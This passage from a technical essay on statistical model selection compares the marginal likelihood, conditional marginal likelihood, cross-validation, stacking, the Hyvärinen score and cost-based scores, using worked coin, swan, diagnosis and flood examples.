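The conditional marginal likelihood looks like an ordinary held-out score, or *validation loss*, except that the model keeps learning from each scored item instead of staying fixed.

Take a coin that gives heads either 10% or 90% of the time, with equal prior probabilities. The training data are one head and one tail, which leave the two possibilities equally likely. Ten more tosses all come up heads. The frozen model forecasts 50% every time and loses 10 bits. The learning model soon works out which coin it has, and its probability for the ten heads is

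$$\tfrac12(0.9)^{10}+\tfrac12(0.1)^{10}=0.174 ,$$

a loss of 2.5 bits. A rival that always says 70% loses 5.1 bits in both cases. The conditional marginal likelihood therefore prefers the uncertain coin model, and the validation loss prefers the rival. Which of them is right depends on whether the chosen model will update in use. Most trained networks don't, although a language model does something similar when it adapts to the examples in its context.

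Kirsch (2024), in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, works out when this difference matters. With enough data, further items no longer change the forecasts, and the average loss per item tends to the same value under the marginal likelihood, its conditional version and cross-validation. All three then rank the models alike, provided the models' limiting losses differ. (The fair coin and the learning coin have the same limiting loss on fair tosses.) With less data, the rankings can differ if the model whose prior best suits the data has a higher limiting loss than another model.

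Kirsch also found a mistake in the code behind the network comparison by Lotfi and colleagues. To estimate the conditional marginal likelihood, one draws sets of weights from the posterior, multiplies together each set's probabilities for all the held-out labels, and averages the products. The code instead averaged each label's probabilities across the sets before multiplying, which gives the validation loss. In the coin example, the correct calculation gives 2.5 bits and the code's gives 10.

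Lotfi and colleagues corrected the code and replied that the error affected one panel of one figure, that the new results were qualitatively the same, and that most of their experiments were exact. They added that they had meant the conditional marginal likelihood as a slight change to the marginal likelihood to make it follow generalisation better, not as a replacement for cross-validation.

When Kirsch compared the old and new figures, the validation loss that the first version had computed by accident matched test accuracy better than the corrected conditional marginal likelihood did. For one family of networks, the corrected values were nearly identical to the validation loss of a single set of weights, and using 100 sets of weights instead of 20 made little difference. This suggests that the estimate wasn't capturing how one held-out label should change the forecast of the next. Kirsch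 made these comparisons by eye, so they are only moderate evidence, but they give no reason to prefer the conditional marginal likelihood to a validation loss for choosing a network that will stay frozen.

Kirsch's own experiment gives reason for caution about every score in this group. It compared three settings of the prior and noise, all wrong to some degree, in a linear regression with 64 inputs and up to 500 training points. The full marginal likelihood didn't identify the model with the best forecasts. The conditional marginal likelihood, with half the data as the start-up phase, identified it only after about four fifths of the data had come in.

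For a model that will stay frozen, a held-out score at close to the final training size is the most direct measure. The conditional marginal likelihood is more useful for tuning. Lotfi and colleagues point out that following its gradient can tune thousands of prior settings at once, which would be impractical with ordinary cross-validation.

### Finding the true structure

When the question is which theory is right, Lotfi and colleagues recommend the marginal likelihood. Their example is the orbit of Mercury. Early in the twentieth century, astronomers could explain its irregularities with an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law or general relativity. General relativity fitted the observed orbit and could have fitted hardly any other, so its marginal likelihood is much higher than those of the more adjustable explanations.

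Leave-one-out cross-validation handles such questions less well. Gronau and Wagenmakers showed this for the balanced coin, as described earlier, and also for a general law such as "all swans are white". One model says that the probability of a white swan is exactly 1. The other has an unknown probability and a Dirichlet prior with pseudo-counts a for white and b for other colours. If every swan is white, the leave-one-out difference in favour of the law approaches

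$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\; n\ln\frac{a+b+n-1}{a+n-1}=b\ \text{nats} .$$

The limit of the law's weight depends on the prior. It is 73% with a uniform prior and 99% with b = 5. With Jeffreys' prior, the weight is 67% after one white swan, and each further white swan lowers it slightly, towards 62%. Under the marginal likelihood with a uniform prior, the Bayes factor for the law after n white swans is n + 1, so it is 101 to 1 after 100 white swans and keeps growing.

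Vehtari and colleagues objected that this assumes one of the candidates is true. Statisticians call that situation *M-closed*, and they call the situation where none of the candidates is true *M-open*. Vehtari and colleagues think real problems are nearly always M-open. In that case, they argue, the marginal likelihood comes to strongly favour the least wrong model as data accumulate, while cross-validation can show no clear winner. This helps when two models are about equally wrong, because the marginal likelihood can swing between giving enormous odds to one and enormous odds to the other. When one model is clearly closer to the truth, a leave-one-out comparison will also favour it more and more strongly.

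In the study of evolutionary trees, *Identifying the Best Approximating Model in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (2023) similarly finds Bayes factors inadequate for picking the best approximating model and recommends leave-one-out cross-validation.

Vehtari and colleagues also said that leave-one-out results should not be turned directly into weights for the models. They prefer *stacking*, which chooses the weights so that the weighted average of the models' forecasts has the lowest leave-one-out log-loss:

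$$\min_{w_k\ge 0,\ \sum_k w_k=1}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\log\Big(\sum_k w_k\,p(x_i\mid x_{-i},M_k)\Big) ,$$

where $x_{-i}$ means all the items except the ith. For the white swans, stacking gives the law a weight of 1, whatever the prior and whatever the number of swans.

Gronau and Wagenmakers (2019), in *Rejoinder*, asked whether two white swans are enough to establish the law that all swans are white. Vehtari and colleagues had raised a similar worry. If the true probability of a white swan is slightly below 1, an all-white sample is likely, and cross-validation then treats future swans as all white too, because it assumes that the observed data represent future data.

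Stacking does worse in their other example, where a coin lands heads in 10 of 20 tosses and three models cover biases below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75. With a uniform prior over the whole range, the middle model has a posterior probability of 99%, but stacking gives it a weight of 0 and splits the weight evenly between the other two. Leaving out a head makes tails slightly more common among the remaining tosses, and vice versa, so the middle model gives each left-out toss a probability of only 0.479. The low model gives a left-out head a probability of 0.221 and a left-out tail 0.776, and the high model does the reverse. Their average gives every left-out toss a higher probability, 0.498. The combined forecast is sensible, but the weights don't show which range contains the bias. Gronau and Wagenmakers acknowledge that stacking was designed for forecasting and may be valuable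 there.

They answer that the list need not include a true model, since Bayes' rule only compares the candidates with one another. They add that a critic who refuses to give probabilities to models known to be false should refuse them to parameter values too, since no value in a false model is true either. The distinction between models and parameter values is thin, because the three ranges of bias can be described as three models or as one model with one parameter. Bayesian averaging gives the same forecast under both descriptions, but stacking treats them differently.

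This is a good defence of the arithmetic, but a poor model can still have a high posterior probability if the others are worse. Gronau and Wagenmakers suggest adding better models. Suppose 999 swans are white and one is black. The black swan refutes the law that all swans are white, so the uniform-prior model has all the posterior probability, which seems absurd to anyone who thinks that nearly all swans are white. That belief can be added as a third model, with pseudo-counts of 100 for white and 1 for other colours. Its marginal likelihood is 83 times that of the uniform-prior model.

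Another option is to redefine the candidates so that they don't overlap, since the trouble with the fair coin came from comparing it with a model that could match its predictions. The rejoinder reports a result by Shiffrin and Chandramouli that leave-one-out then picks the right model in the long run. Suppose one model says that a coin's bias is between 0.49 and 0.51 and the other says that it is outside that range. Whenever the true bias is strictly inside one of the ranges, the wrong model stays worse by at least some fixed amount per toss.

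Much of the disagreement, as with the fair die, is about whether the aim is to forecast or to find out what is true. Gronau and Wagenmakers are psychologists who want to know whether a mental process differs between two groups, and they count "no difference" as a finding. The marginal likelihood is the better tool for deciding whether an effect exists, provided that the prior on the effect's size is defensible and the candidate models pass a check against a simple baseline.

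### Forecasting a label from inputs

A score for all the variables together can favour a model that is bad at predicting the one that matters. Suppose 20 patients each have two test results and a diagnosis. The two tests always agree, and they are positive for 10 patients, 8 of whom have the disease. Of the 10 who test negative, 2 have it. One model uses the first test to predict the second and treats the diagnosis as independent of both. The other uses the first test to predict the diagnosis and treats the second test as independent of the other two variables. All pseudo-counts are 1, and the scores are in bits.

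| Model | Diagnosis | Test 1 | Test 2 | Joint total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests linked | 21.9 | 21.9 | 6.9 | 50.7 |
| Test and diagnosis linked | 17.9 | 21.9 | 21.9 | 61.7 |

The first model is ahead by 11 bits (2,025 to 1) on the joint score, but the second is ahead by 4 bits (16 to 1) on the diagnosis alone. A clinic that chose by the joint score would get a model that gives every new patient a 50% chance of disease, whatever the test results.

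A network with both links would do best on both scores, with a joint total of 46.7 bits. The scores conflict when the candidates can't represent every dependency at once, which is normal with many inputs. Heckerman and Meek therefore distinguish *global* criteria, which are equally sensitive to dependencies among all the variables, from *local* criteria, which focus on how well the inputs predict the label.

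Kontkanen and colleagues tested how much this matters on 18 public data sets with fewer than 15 variables each. Their models were *naive Bayes* classifiers, in which the label influences each input separately and the inputs are otherwise unrelated. Choosing a model meant choosing which inputs to keep. They took up to 500 cases from each data set and split them in half at random 50 times, choosing the inputs on one half and measuring the forecasts on the other. Selecting inputs by the joint marginal likelihood gave more classification errors on average than keeping them all. BIC was much worse, with 11% more errors and a 61% higher log-loss than using every input. The prequential score of the labels alone, averaged over ten random orders, gave the fewest errors and the lowest log-loss. Cross-validation of the labels also did well.

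The 20 patients show how the joint score can favor a naive Bayes classifier that predicts the diagnosis worse. Once the model has a link from the diagnosis to the first test, adding a link to the second improves the joint score by 4 bits, because the diagnosis helps to predict that test. But the classifier then counts the same evidence twice. For a new patient with two positive results, it gives a 90% chance of disease, compared with 75% when it has only the first link. The observed frequency was 80%. If that frequency is right, adding the second link raises the expected log-loss on the diagnosis from 0.73 to 0.79 bits.

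Another option is to model only the label given the inputs, as regression does, which removes the potentially misleading input score. Heckerman and Meek warn that this can discard knowledge. In a naive Bayes model, the pattern of the inputs carries information about how they relate to the label, even for patients without a diagnosis, and a regression ignores that information. They admit that the regression may predict better in practice.

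### Vague priors and the Hyvärinen score

For comparisons under improper priors, Dawid and Musio proposed a score based on slope and curvature, as mentioned earlier. The usual choice is the *Hyvärinen score*, which for a forecast density q and an outcome x is

$$H(x,q)=2\,\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\ln q(x)+\left(\frac{d}{dx}\ln q(x)\right)^2 .$$

Multiplying q by a constant adds a constant to ln q, which disappears when we differentiate. For a normal forecast with mean m and variance v, the score is (x − m)²/v² − 2/v. Lower is better, and the expected score is lowest when m and v are the true mean and variance, so it rewards honest forecasts, as log-loss does.

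In the earlier model with normal observations of variance 1 and an unknown mean, the log-loss of the first forecast grows without limit as the prior on the mean widens. The forecast's Hyvärinen score instead rises towards 0, its exact value under a flat prior, so no start-up phase is necessary.

The drawback is that the total now depends on the order of the data, even for a Bayesian model that treats the items as independent. For example, the order matters when comparing a flat prior on the mean with a mean fixed at 0 on the observations 0, 0 and 2.5.

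| Order | Unknown mean, flat prior | Mean fixed at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 2.5, 0, 0 | −0.08 | 0.25 |

The fixed mean wins in the first order and loses in the second.

Applying the Hyvärinen score once, to the joint density of all the data, restores order invariance. For the flat-prior model this gives $\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2-2(n-1)$, or 0.17 here, against 0.25 for the fixed mean. But the penalty for the extra parameter then no longer grows with n. The model with the unknown mean scores better whenever z² is above 2, where z is the usual test statistic. If the true mean is 0, that happens 16% of the time at any sample size, the same rate as for leave-one-out. The one-step version keeps a growing penalty, with an expected total of about ln n for one useless parameter when the variance is 1. It is therefore the better choice for finding the true structure under an improper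 prior, averaged over several orders if the data have no natural order.

The Hyvärinen score also requires a smooth density, so in this form it can't be used for counts or labels. Its size depends on the units of measurement, which makes it awkward to add up over variables measured in different units.

### When mistakes have known costs

Log-loss and squared error are both *proper* scores, meaning that honest forecasts minimise the expected loss, but they can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. Suppose a river floods on one day in 100, and one forecaster always gives a flood a probability of 0.1% while another always gives 3%. The second forecaster has the lower expected log-loss, but the first has the lower expected squared error.

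| Forecast | Log-loss (bits) | Squared error | Cost if a flood does £50 of damage | Cost if it does £500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.1 | 0.998 | £50 | £500 |
| 3% | 9.4 | 1.030 | £100 | £100 |

The last two columns assume that protection costs £1 a day and prevents all the damage, and that people buy it whenever the forecast makes it worthwhile. They therefore buy it when the forecast is above 2% if the damage would be £50, and above 0.2% if it would be £500. The second forecaster has the better log-loss and the first has the better squared error, but either can have the lower total cost, depending on the size of the damage. If the costs are known, the sensible score is the total cost of the decisions that each forecaster's probabilities would have led to. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because two forecasts that lead to the same decision get the same score.

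Kontkanen and colleagues argue that anyone who knows the loss function in advance should use it to choose the model. The prequential loop works with any loss without other changes, but the marginal likelihood is much harder to adapt.

When outcomes are numerical and no particular loss function applies, a common alternative is the *continuous ranked probability score*. It takes the squared error of the forecast probability that the outcome falls below each possible threshold and sums the results. The score is in the units of the data. An outlier adds roughly its distance from the forecast, whereas under log-loss with a normal forecast it adds an amount that grows with the square of that distance. A single misread instrument therefore affects the total less.

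The sum of any score other than log-loss does not equal the negative log marginal likelihood, and it can't be read as the length of a compressed file or as a gambler's winnings. It can also change with the order of the data. Under Laplace's rule, the tosses HHT and HTH both have a log-loss of 3.58 bits, but their squared errors sum to 0.924 and 0.944. Tests that work on item-by-item score differences, such as Giacomini and White's, still apply.

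### From purpose to score

| Purpose | Score | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a forecaster's whole record, or compress a sequence | Full prequential score | Early forecasts depend on the prior |
| Decide which of several stated theories is right | Marginal likelihood | Vary the prior and include a simple baseline |
| Pick a model that will stay frozen in use | Held-out log-loss near the final training size | Small differences are mostly noise |
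| Pick a model that will keep learning in use | Prequential score after a start-up phase | The choice of starting point can change the winner |
| Combine several imperfect models into one forecast | Stacking | The weights don't measure plausibility |
| Forecast a label from inputs | Prequential score of the labels alone, or their cross-validation | Average over orders if the data have none |
| Compare smooth densities under improper priors | One-step Hyvärinen score | Depends on order and units |
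| Make decisions with known costs | Total cost of the resulting decisions | Ignores differences that change no decision |
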